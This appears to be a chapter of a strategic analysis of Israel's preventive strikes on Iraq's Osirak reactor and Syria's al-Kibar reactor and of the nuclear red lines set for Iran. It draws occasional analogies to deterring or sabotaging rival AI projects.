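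Israel officially explained the strike the next day, in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). According to the letter, Israel had learned that the reactor would start up at the beginning of either July or September. After that the reactor would be "hot", and bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of residents. The letter said that no Israeli government could contemplate that, so if Israel had waited, it would have had to watch passively while Iraq made bombs.

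Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Once a reactor runs, splitting uranium atoms produces fission products, many of them intensely radioactive, which an explosion could scatter. The American physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the claim that an attack on the working reactor would have contaminated Baghdad. The start-up date is also disputed. But Israel's decision depended on what its leaders believed about the contamination and the start-up date, and both beliefs favoured an early strike.

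Under the warning test in the previous section, the time to respond runs out when the other state finishes making its bomb material. Israel believed that its time to respond at Osirak would run out before Iraq had made any. Even on Israel's own figure of 8 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq would have needed about a year of undetected operation to accumulate a significant quantity, and then more time to separate the plutonium and build a weapon. Israel could have spent that year looking for proof of misuse, but by its own reasoning it could not then have bombed the reactor. So it attacked before the reactor began operating, when it had the least evidence of how Iraq would use it.

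Israel was to vote three weeks after the strike, which may have given Begin a second deadline. He accused the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, of having opposed the strike, and Peres's Labor Party replied that Begin had timed it to win votes, as JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics* reported. The two charges can both be true. A prime minister who expected his successor to leave the reactor alone would have had a reason to act before the election even if the strike gained him nothing politically.

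### Two raids

Iran attacked Osirak before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, in the opening days of the Iran-Iraq war, two Phantom jets broke away from a raid on a nearby power station and bombed the reactor site, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. They did little damage, and the CIA reported that they had hit "only secondary buildings", according to FlaglerLive. Iraq responded by building earth banks, adding camouflage and seeking blast-proof doors and alarm systems abroad.

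On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s, supported by F-15s, crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed the Osirak reactor in under two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel had picked a Sunday, hoping that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be off work, and its letter to the United Nations wrongly stated that none had been hurt.

The bombs destroyed the reactor vessel and the control room, both above ground. Many underground components survived with little or no damage, and the CIA thought French engineers could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. Iraq also still had the 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium that France had supplied as fuel.

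### The Begin doctrine and Resolution 487

The Israeli government ended its letter with a general rule: it would under no circumstances allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Begin then told the American network CBS that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel", according to The Jerusalem Post. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine. Begin also promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, though he expected rebuilding to take "many years".

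The doctrine sets a broad, vague red line. It specifies no enrichment level, stockpile or type of plant, and "develop" could cover anything from teaching physics to finishing a warhead. That leaves Israel free to decide case by case, but an adversary can't tell which step will trigger a strike and has little reason to stop just short of it. Later governments still treated the doctrine as a precedent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces it from Osirak to the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 and then to Iran.

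Other governments rejected the justification. On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. *Resolution 487 (1981)* also describes the attack as a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards regime, affirms Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology and supports compensation for Iraq. It calls on Israel, which had never joined the NPT, to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Iraq had accepted inspection and the IAEA had found its conduct satisfactory, but Israel bombed its reactor anyway, so a government in Iraq's position might reasonably ask what it gained by letting inspectors in.

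The Council imposed no sanctions. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel because American law allowed Israel to use the aircraft only in legitimate self-defence, but it resumed deliveries within months. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021). When the IAEA's 1982 conference voted against Israel's credentials, the American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away from the agency until the following February.

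### Iraq's secret programme

Before the strike, Saddam had imprisoned two of his senior nuclear scientists, and the war with Iran was using up Iraq's money. Braut-Hegghammer describes a nuclear weapons programme in "drift", without clear political direction or basic organisation. Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) reprints her finding that Iraq had no dedicated weapons organisation, staff or budget before June 1981, and that a clandestine programme began that September.

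That same month Saddam brought back one of the jailed scientists, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who went on to run the programme. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq would need a way to deter Israel in future and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar advised him to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would look like a confession, whereas inside the treaty Iraq could "learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors could keep visiting Tuwaitha and confirming that the reactor was in ruins.

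Iraq now turned to enriching uranium, which it could do without a foreign reactor or the French technicians who came with one. Its scientists worked on centrifuges and on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend streams of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope lands apart from the heavier one. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and to fit walls that would blow outwards and leave the frame standing for quick repair. Between 1985 and 1988 Iraq also worked on a secret plutonium reactor, for which it planned to salvage pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak, but the project never got past theoretical studies.

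Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures need some care because he takes them from Jafar's memoir and from a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggerating. The journalist Bob Woodward gives a lower number, 5,000 people, in a passage reprinted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*. Even if the totals are right, they don't measure how much of the growth the strike caused. Saddam already wanted a bomb before the strike, and the war with Iran gave him another reason to want one.

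The timing is better evidence, because a weapons organisation that did not exist in June had a leader and a goal by September, and the leader recalled Saddam giving the attack as the reason. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded more narrowly in the Duelfer Report that the strike and the failure to replace the reactor had compelled Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment programme by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

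On 17 August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in eventually acquiring a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Two years after the strike, the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", though it noticed more attention to secrecy. By Braut-Hegghammer's dating, the secret programme had by then been under way for about 21 months. The CIA looked mainly at reactors. Its analysts thought Iraq would have no bomb material before the 1990s without significant new foreign help, and even then would depend on buying a large reactor from abroad.

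The CIA's assessment also suggests a quite different response to being bombed. Iraq was in talks to buy a nuclear power station, and the analysts guessed that it wanted one because a power reactor could supply some plutonium and because the world would censure Israel much more strongly for bombing a civilian reactor. Iraq never bought the power station.

### What inspectors found after 1991

The secret programme came to light because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. Inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 were shocked at how far the programme had advanced. The American-led coalition had planned its bombing with incomplete knowledge of the enrichment effort and missed significant parts of it, which the inspectors then had to destroy.

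According to Jafar, Iraq had only a single centrifuge in working order when it invaded Kuwait, but it could manufacture others and intended to install 1,000 of them in a hidden plant. He expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb by then. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thought Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995. Iraq had bought the centrifuge technology in West Germany and a separation facility in Yugoslavia while remaining an NPT member in apparently good standing.

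After invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash programme to turn its safeguarded research-reactor fuel into one weapon. It planned to use some 50 centrifuges to enrich 14 kg of uranium from 80% to 93%, then add the 12 kg that France had delivered for Osirak. Together they held about 22 kg of U-235, slightly less than a significant quantity. Some UN inspectors thought Iraq might have assembled a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts this because in the spring of 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not built the centrifuges or mastered making the uranium gas to feed them.

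Accounts differ widely on how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer puts it "on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability", whereas Jafar's schedule for the centrifuge plant implies that Iraq needed another two or three years. The crash programme explains part of the difference, because building one improvised device is a much smaller task than building a plant that can keep producing material.

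### Did the strike buy a decade?

Israeli leaders have claimed that the strike bought at least ten years, and former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at as many as fifteen. The claim gained force in 1990, when American troops were massing in Saudi Arabia. Israeli specialists said then that without the raid Iraq would already have had enough Osirak plutonium for weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the pilots in person. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, made the most careful version of the argument, writing that the strike only had to delay the programme until Saddam blundered into a war that would end it.

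Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter regards as the strike's ablest defender, argues that losing the reactor delayed Iraq by forcing it to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where shortages and engineering problems defeated it. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, since she also thinks enrichment was harder and slower. Iraq had not built a bomb by 1991.

But that comparison needs an estimate of what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, and Tamsett's is implausible. He puts Osirak's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli figure and 25 times the CIA's lower one. Inspectors would also have stayed at an intact Osirak, and French staff were to remain until 1989, only a year before the invasion of Kuwait. Even with the plutonium, Iraq would have had to design a weapon, and in 1991 its scientists had still not worked out the explosive lenses or the neutron initiator that starts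 the chain reaction. Hamza has claimed that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the strike, but Reiter points out that a much smaller team with much less money would have had to solve those problems sooner.

One weakness in Reiter's argument is his assumption that France would have cut off the fuel once it suspected cheating. In 1983 the CIA still thought that neither France nor Italy would break off nuclear dealings with a major oil supplier, though it expected both to insist on tougher safeguards. Reiter also concedes that effective inspection might eventually have pushed Iraq into a secret programme anyway. In that case, the strike affected when that programme began and perhaps how large it was, and without the strike Iraq might have been a few years further behind in 1991.

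On balance, the evidence that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb is strong, because it is based on the reactor's design and on estimates from several governments. The evidence that the strike set off a more determined effort is good, but it relies on the recollections of a few Iraqi scientists, some of whom had reputations to protect. The claim of a ten-year delay has the weakest support, because it treats the time Iraq actually took as time the strike added.

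Braut-Hegghammer cautions against treating Iraq's reaction as typical. She suggests that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole fuel cycle can rebuild quickly and has more reason to. Iraq fell between the two, with trained scientists, oil money and foreign firms willing to sell to it. Its nuclear program was still running nine years after the raid, and Jafar and Albright estimated that it would have had enough uranium for its first bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

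## Syria, 2007: the strike on the al-Kibar reactor

Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, about six months after learning what the building was. France had sold Osirak to Iraq openly, and Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on it. Syria, like Iraq, belonged to the NPT, but it told the agency nothing about its reactor and hid it so well that American analysts suspected a nuclear project for years before they could identify the reactor.

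### How Syria hid the reactor

The reactor stood near the Euphrates at al-Kibar, in the province of Deir ez-Zor. It was a gas-graphite reactor, a type that produces plutonium efficiently and that France had refused to sell Iraq in the 1970s. Such reactors run on natural uranium, so their owner doesn't need an enrichment plant.

American officials described the project to reporters the following April, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They estimated that nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria had begun as early as 1997 and that construction had probably started in 2001. The design resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and no other country had built one like it in 35 years. The officials thought North Korea had helped Syria for cash. Accounts differ on who paid. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's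 nuclear secrets* (2026), the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Iran financed the reactor, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed over whether Iran knew what its money was for.

Syria used thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise the reactor hall's outline, which resembled Yongbyon's. The building had no power lines, and its cooling system wasn't visible because pipes carried river water to an underground tank. It sat in a canyon, behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below.

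Few Syrians knew about the project either. Mohammed Suleiman, a brigadier general who advised President Bashar al-Assad on strategic weapons, ran it outside the regular defence establishment. Bergman writes that Suleiman distrusted electronic communications and sent sensitive messages by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. Technicians at the site knew only about their own tasks.

### How Israel and the United States identified it

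In 2001 American analysts had signs of contact between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They then searched satellite images and found a large building, but its exterior was already complete and nothing about it suggested a reactor.

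Israel started later. Amos Yadlin, then head of its military intelligence, has put Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". According to David Makovsky's account in The New Yorker, the breakthrough came in early March 2007, when Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, and copied files from his computer while he was at an IAEA board meeting. The files included photographs from inside the reactor building. Another book describes a similar operation in a London hotel that July. American officials would not say where their own photographs came from, but they had them by the spring, which fits the Vienna account better.

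Dozens of these photographs were taken over a period of time, some of them before the false walls were built. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and a pattern of openings for fuel and control rods much like the one at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. Without the photographs, the satellite images would have remained ambiguous.

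By then Syria had been building for about six years. It finished the pump house and the pipeline in early August 2007, and the Americans could see no outside work left. They assumed that the reactor might start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Under the warning test, detection had taken up nearly all the time available, leaving about six months to decide and act. As at Osirak, the deadline was the reactor's start-up, well before Syria could have had any plutonium. Yadlin recalls an estimate that Israel had about two months. If that estimate dates from March, it was too pessimistic, because the reactor still wasn't running in September.

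### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons programme

American intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions about al-Kibar, with a separate confidence level for each.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs matched to satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear activities | High | Contacts going back a decade |
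| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | The design, and cargo that probably went to the site |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other use made sense, but no other part of a weapons programme had turned up |

The officials said that they believed all four conclusions, and that a level such as "low" described how much evidence supported a conclusion. They had reached the last conclusion by elimination. The reactor could not supply electricity and was poorly suited to research, and they thought Syria would have accepted the expense and political risk only for a weapon. They also considered whether the plutonium was meant for North Korea, and decided it probably was not.

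The officials knew of no reprocessing plant in the al-Kibar area that could separate the plutonium, and they had not detected work on a weapon. When a reporter suggested that the project made no sense without reprocessing, one official agreed.

One official said the agencies now separated evidence from assessment because of lessons from "previous experience", presumably the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

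### Why Bush declined and Israel went ahead

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, showed Bush the evidence and asked the United States to destroy the reactor, but Bush declined. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush explains that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies told him it had a weapons programme, and they could say so only with low confidence. He may well have believed that Syria had such a programme, but four years after invading Iraq over weapons that did not exist, he would have had to defend another attack with evidence his own agencies considered thin.

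Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand its removal. The officials at the briefing described options that combined diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it ran. In effect, the United States would have publicly set a red line for a single reactor a few months before it could start.

Olmert thought that this would not be enough. Assad would have learned from exposure that his secret was out while he still had time to start the reactor, and bombing a running reactor could have spread fallout, the same concern that had hurried Israel in 1981. Assad's government stalled the IAEA for most of the next sixteen years, which gives Olmert's doubts some support. But by then the reactor was gone and Assad had no valuable site under threat of attack, so the stalling is a poor guide to how he would have answered an ultimatum in 2007.

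Israel and the United States agreed that the building was a reactor but differed over how much proof of its purpose an attack required, probably because being wrong would have had different consequences for each. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, whereas for the United States the larger risk was another war begun on bad intelligence. American officials say that Israel neither asked for a "green light" nor received one, and that the United States shared intelligence but did not help with targeting.

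Israeli aircraft entered Syria on the night of 5 September and bombed the building early the next morning, collapsing the central reactor hall. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair". Syria had not yet loaded the reactor with fuel.

### The silence afterwards

Israel did not acknowledge the strike. The United States briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but otherwise kept its intelligence secret for seven months, The Washington Times (2008) reported. Some members of Congress complained about the secrecy. The administration argued that public confirmation would have put Assad under heavy pressure to retaliate, risking a regional war.

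Assad also had a reason to stay silent, because admitting the loss meant admitting that he had broken his safeguards obligations. Syria covered the ruins with tarpaulins, blew up what remained on 10 October, buried the debris and put a new metal building on top. Assad told a Qatari newspaper that the site had been "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Both sides could therefore act as though nothing had happened that required a response.

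Syria did not retaliate, but that does not prove that Israeli and American silence about the strike was the reason. Syria still did not retaliate after the United States released its photographs of the reactor in April 2008. The delay may have reduced the pressure on Assad to retaliate, as American officials hoped, or he may never have wanted a war with a much stronger neighbour. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until March 2018, when Syria was seven years into a civil war.

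The secrecy hindered the IAEA's investigation. The agency's director general told its board about the alleged reactor only on 2 June 2008, nine months after the strike, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria had cleared the site by then.

The strike also did little for deterrence. Israel had announced no red line for Syria beyond the general Begin doctrine, which evidently did not stop Assad from building a reactor, though it may have given him a reason to hide it. Nobody warned him about al-Kibar, so he never had the chance to stop in response to a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI rivals to know in advance how each side will respond, but Israel attacked al-Kibar without giving such notice. The strike therefore provides some evidence about whether sabotage can work, but hardly any about whether threatening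 it would change a government's mind. Covert sabotage of an AI project might let its victim save face in the same way, but other states would learn less from it than from an open attack.

### What the inspectors found

IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar in June 2008 and took samples that contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency replied that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. Syria then refused to discuss the site in substance. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency still could not assess three other locations it suspected were connected to the reactor (IAEA, 2012).

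Inspectors sampled those three locations in 2024, the year Assad fell. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that the inspectors found many particles of natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Syria's new government promised the agency unrestricted access.

On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a site outside Damascus that the agency had not known about. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, went there in August with a team that had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and the agency confirmed that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at home (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in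 Iran*, 2026). Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the inspectors also saw a large store of graphite. At al-Kibar, excavators had uncovered the cooling system, and the agency confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, which it had previously called only "very likely".

The new findings partly fill the gap that had troubled American analysts. One of the three related locations was for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). So Syria had intended to separate plutonium, although there is no public evidence that it built a working plant. The agencies' low confidence in 2007 fairly reflected the evidence they had, but Syria had got further than that evidence showed.

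The reactor's weapons purpose is still an inference nineteen years after the strike, so a government that had waited for proof of intent would still not have it. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons but cautioned that intentions "cannot be judged".

The IAEA's board voted unanimously on 9 September 2026 to end the case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear Activities*. But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said that the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help remained unknown, Zappei and Colborne (2026) reported in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*.

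### Why Syria did not rebuild

As far as anyone knows, Syria never replaced the reactor. Iraq, by contrast, started a secret weapons programme within three months of losing Osirak.

Much of the difference comes from what Israel destroyed. Syria had one suitable reactor and no known enrichment plant, so without the reactor it could not turn its natural uranium into bomb material. Yadlin says that Israel aimed at the main building because any uranium elsewhere would lose its value once the reactor was destroyed. The hidden store supports his reasoning, because Syria kept its fuel rods, its graphite and perhaps its fuel-making equipment, and in nineteen years they brought it no closer to a bomb.

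Replacing the reactor would have been hard. Syria had relied on North Korea for the design and the most important expertise. A second attempt would have needed the same supplier and a new hiding place, and American and Israeli intelligence were now looking for both. Syria also lost Suleiman, who ran the project, when Israeli commandos shot him at a resort on the Syrian coast on 1 August 2008. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, which fits Syria much better than Iraq.

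The civil war that began in March 2011 would probably have stopped any reactor project, so the long absence of a replacement is weaker evidence of the strike's effect than it seems. The three and a half years before the war are better evidence, because Assad was secure then and apparently did not try again. A second project could have gone undetected, as the first did for years, but the access that inspectors gained in 2026 makes a large undiscovered project less likely. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two further locations that August, though they were still waiting for sample results.

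In a 2012 interview with Jacob Hale Russell, Makovsky warned against assuming that the apparent success in Syria would be repeated in Iran. Iran made its own centrifuges and had more than one enrichment plant, one of them inside a mountain.

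## Iran, 2012 to 2018: a declared stockpile limit and a one-year breakout agreement

Israel had bombed Osirak and al-Kibar without telling Iraq or Syria which step would bring an attack. Iran's enrichment plants were too well protected for Israel to be sure of destroying them in one raid, and in September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly set a limit on how much enriched uranium Iran could accumulate. Three years later Iran agreed with six other governments on a much broader set of limits, which aimed to keep it a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

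Iran's breakout time kept shrinking while it stayed under Netanyahu's limit, but grew several times longer under the 2015 agreement, whose main limits Iran kept to while the United States was a party. Most of the difference comes from how many of the factors that determine breakout time each one limited.

### The line on the cartoon bomb

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, published as *The Red Line*, Netanyahu compared a nuclear bomb to gunpowder with a fuse. The gunpowder is enriched uranium, which takes years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants to make. The fuse is the detonator, which he said Iran could make within a year, perhaps within months, in a classroom-sized workshop that intelligence agencies might never find. He put the red line at enrichment because the enrichment plants were "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and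 credibly target".

Netanyahu then held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it. Iran had finished the low-enrichment stage, he said, and would finish the medium-enrichment stage by the next spring or summer. From there it would need a few months, possibly a few weeks, to enrich enough uranium for its first bomb. He had drawn the line just before the end of the medium stage. He predicted that Iran would back down when faced with a red line, which would give sanctions and diplomacy more time.

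The speech gave no figure in kilograms, but Israeli officials later put the amount at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. Other estimates of the amount needed for a bomb ranged from 250 to 260 kg. These are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two-thirds uranium, so 240 kg of gas contains roughly 162 kg of uranium. That is more than the 126 to 136 kg calculated earlier for one significant quantity, and it is consistent with hurried enrichment that leaves about 5% U-235 in the waste.

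The date is also consistent with Iran's stockpile and production rate. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* reported that Iran had 91.4 kg of the gas in August 2012. Iran then made about 15 kg a month over the following months. If it had kept all of that as gas, it would have reached 240 kg around June 2013.

### What Iran did with its uranium

Iran sent part of its 20% enriched uranium gas to a plant at Esfahan, which turned it into oxide for the fuel of a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA's quarterly figures show the effect on the gas stockpile.

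| IAEA report | 20% uranium made so far | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| November 2012 | 232 kg | 135 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |

By February 2013, Iran had put about 111 kg into conversion (Collina and Davenport, 2013, *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*). Without this conversion, Iran would have crossed Netanyahu's line before the end of 2012.

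That March, officials and analysts told Reuters that Iran had held off the Israeli threat by controlling the size of its stockpile. *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*, the Reuters report as carried by The Forward, said several Israeli officials had privately admitted that the red line had receded, maybe indefinitely. Iran never reached 240 kg, and on this reading Netanyahu's prediction came true.

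The timing makes it harder to credit the speech. *What is the zone of immunity?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recorded that by August 2012, a month before Netanyahu spoke, Iran had already converted or begun converting 97.9 kg, over half of what it had made. The amount in conversion then hardly changed until November, and the stock of gas rose by almost half. Iran resumed converting only that winter, as the stock approached the line. By then it may have been responding to the speech, or to the Israeli threats that preceded it, or making reactor fuel. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in the week of the speech that he did not take the threat of an Israeli strike seriously, but he would probably have said so even if he had.

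Meanwhile, Iran added centrifuges, which the red line did not cover. It doubled the number installed at Fordow, its underground plant near Qom, to 2,140 between May and August 2012 and had 2,710 by February 2013, though only 696 were running. At Natanz, its main plant, it began installing IR-2m centrifuges, which enrich three to five times as fast as the old model. It had almost 700 of these by July 2013, according to Critical Threats' *The Iranian Nuclear Program* (2013), and about 1,000 by early 2014.

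These additions shortened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, estimated that time at 60 to 180 days in November 2011 and at 28 to 103 days a year later. In July 2013, a research group led by the former inspector David Albright warned that by mid-2014 Iran might be able to produce the material before inspectors noticed, as the Star Tribune's *Iran is on nuclear-arms fast track, report says* (2013) reported.

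An Israeli official told Reuters that Iran could exploit the limit by building up 230 to 240 kg, making the last few kilograms between the inspectors' weekly visits, and moving everything to a secret site. Gary Samore, until recently Obama's adviser on proliferation, doubted that Iran would risk this for a single bomb's worth. He said nobody, "including the Iranians", knew exactly how much 20% uranium a bomb would take, and he sometimes called the line a "red zone". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, thought no government would decide on war over a few kilograms. He faulted Netanyahu for focusing on 20% uranium, because Iran could push the line back for as long as it liked while improving its centrifuges.

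Michael Singh of the Washington Institute had pointed out the same weakness within two weeks of the speech. Singh (2012) argued in *Defining Our Red Lines* that Iran could control the pace of the confrontation by running more centrifuges to increase its stock and converting uranium to reduce it. He added that Iran could enrich small batches to a higher level without first accumulating enough 20% uranium for a bomb. He wanted red lines on enrichment levels, centrifuges, inspectors' access and secret sites as well as the stock.

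The two readings are compatible. The red line probably gave Iran an extra reason to limit one stockpile. Iran lost little by doing so, because it had a use for the oxide and could turn it back into gas later with some effort. There is no sign that the red line slowed the rest of the programme.

### A weapon, or the capability to build one

The United States had drawn its red line at a later stage of Iran's nuclear progress. President Barack Obama repeatedly said that he would not accept "Iran having a nuclear weapon". Netanyahu and Mitt Romney, Obama's Republican opponent in 2012, wanted to stop Iran at a "nuclear weapons capability", which most people took to mean one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Seventy-four senators signed a similarly worded letter to Obama that December. Netanyahu's red line at 20% uranium was at an even earlier stage.

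*Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) traces the disagreement to whether Iran would test a device before fielding any weapons. A test would give other governments an unmistakable signal, since a worldwide network of sensors makes a secret nuclear test practically impossible. But if Iran might build bombs without testing, the uranium would be the last thing outsiders could reliably track. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, raised this problem. If Iran went to the threshold and stopped, he asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?"

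Hymans and Gratias side with Obama. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, they count only Israel as having almost certainly fielded them without testing. Israel reportedly had data from French tests, American help in keeping quiet, and institutions strong enough to keep a secret for decades. Iran, by contrast, had quarrelling factions that boasted about the nuclear programme, and it regularly tested new missiles before putting them into service. A state can also have enough nuclear material for a bomb without having a working one. Japan has thousands of significant quantities but no bomb, and North Korea's first test, in 2006, fizzled.

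Part of this case is weaker for uranium than for plutonium. North Korea was testing a plutonium device, which is harder to design, and the United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design. But that design used far more than one significant quantity, so if Iran had only enough material for one efficient bomb, it would have had more need to test.

A larger problem is that Hymans and Gratias ask when a state has become a nuclear power, whereas Netanyahu was asking at what stage "we can no longer stop" it. Their answer could be correct but come too late for an attacker to act on. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) describes how Iran might stockpile enriched uranium, build several crude devices, scatter them, and only then test one. An attacker would then have to hit many more targets than a few enrichment plants, and could not be sure how many weapons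 Iran had left after a strike.

A government setting a red line on AI recursion would face a similar choice between forbidding anyone to run a recursion and forbidding possession of the models and chips that would make one possible. Forbidding possession leaves more time to respond, but it covers many more projects that would never have become recursions.

### The zone of immunity

Israel also had a military reason to draw its line early. In November 2011 its defence minister, Ehud Barak, began warning that in under a year Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", beyond the reach of an Israeli attack. His main worry was the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies an estimated 80 metres underground. The United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute that draws on interviews with officials from both countries,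 quotes Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, telling Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye" while America could "deliver the knockout punch".

Israel and the United States faced the same Iranian breakout time but had different windows in which to respond. Israel expected its window to close when Fordow was ready, however long Iran then took to enrich uranium. The start-up date at Osirak had set the same kind of deadline. Once Fordow was ready, Israel would have to rely on an American promise to act. Barak told Obama that "there are no future contracts in statesmanship" and that no leader could commit himself to what he would do in a year or two.

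Barak's reasoning also changed the purpose of an attack. He accepted that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a weapon, but said that Khamenei was waiting until the programme was safe from attack. Zenko observed in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* that if Washington accepted this, it could no longer rely on the one event American intelligence had been watching for, an order to build a bomb. Any strike would then target a latent capability. Such a capability may deter enemies who fear provoking a rush to build a bomb, but it can also invite a preventive attack, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) notes.

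The RUSI analysis found the zone of immunity too vague to serve as a threshold. Barak had combined Fordow's protection with the growth of Iran's uranium stock and the number of its centrifuges. There was almost no evidence that Iran was making Fordow harder to destroy. More uranium and centrifuges shortened breakout, but they would make Iran immune only if it could finish before anyone noticed and attacked. In 2012 breakout still took months, and inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice. The analysis concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, useful for persuading allies to tighten sanctions.

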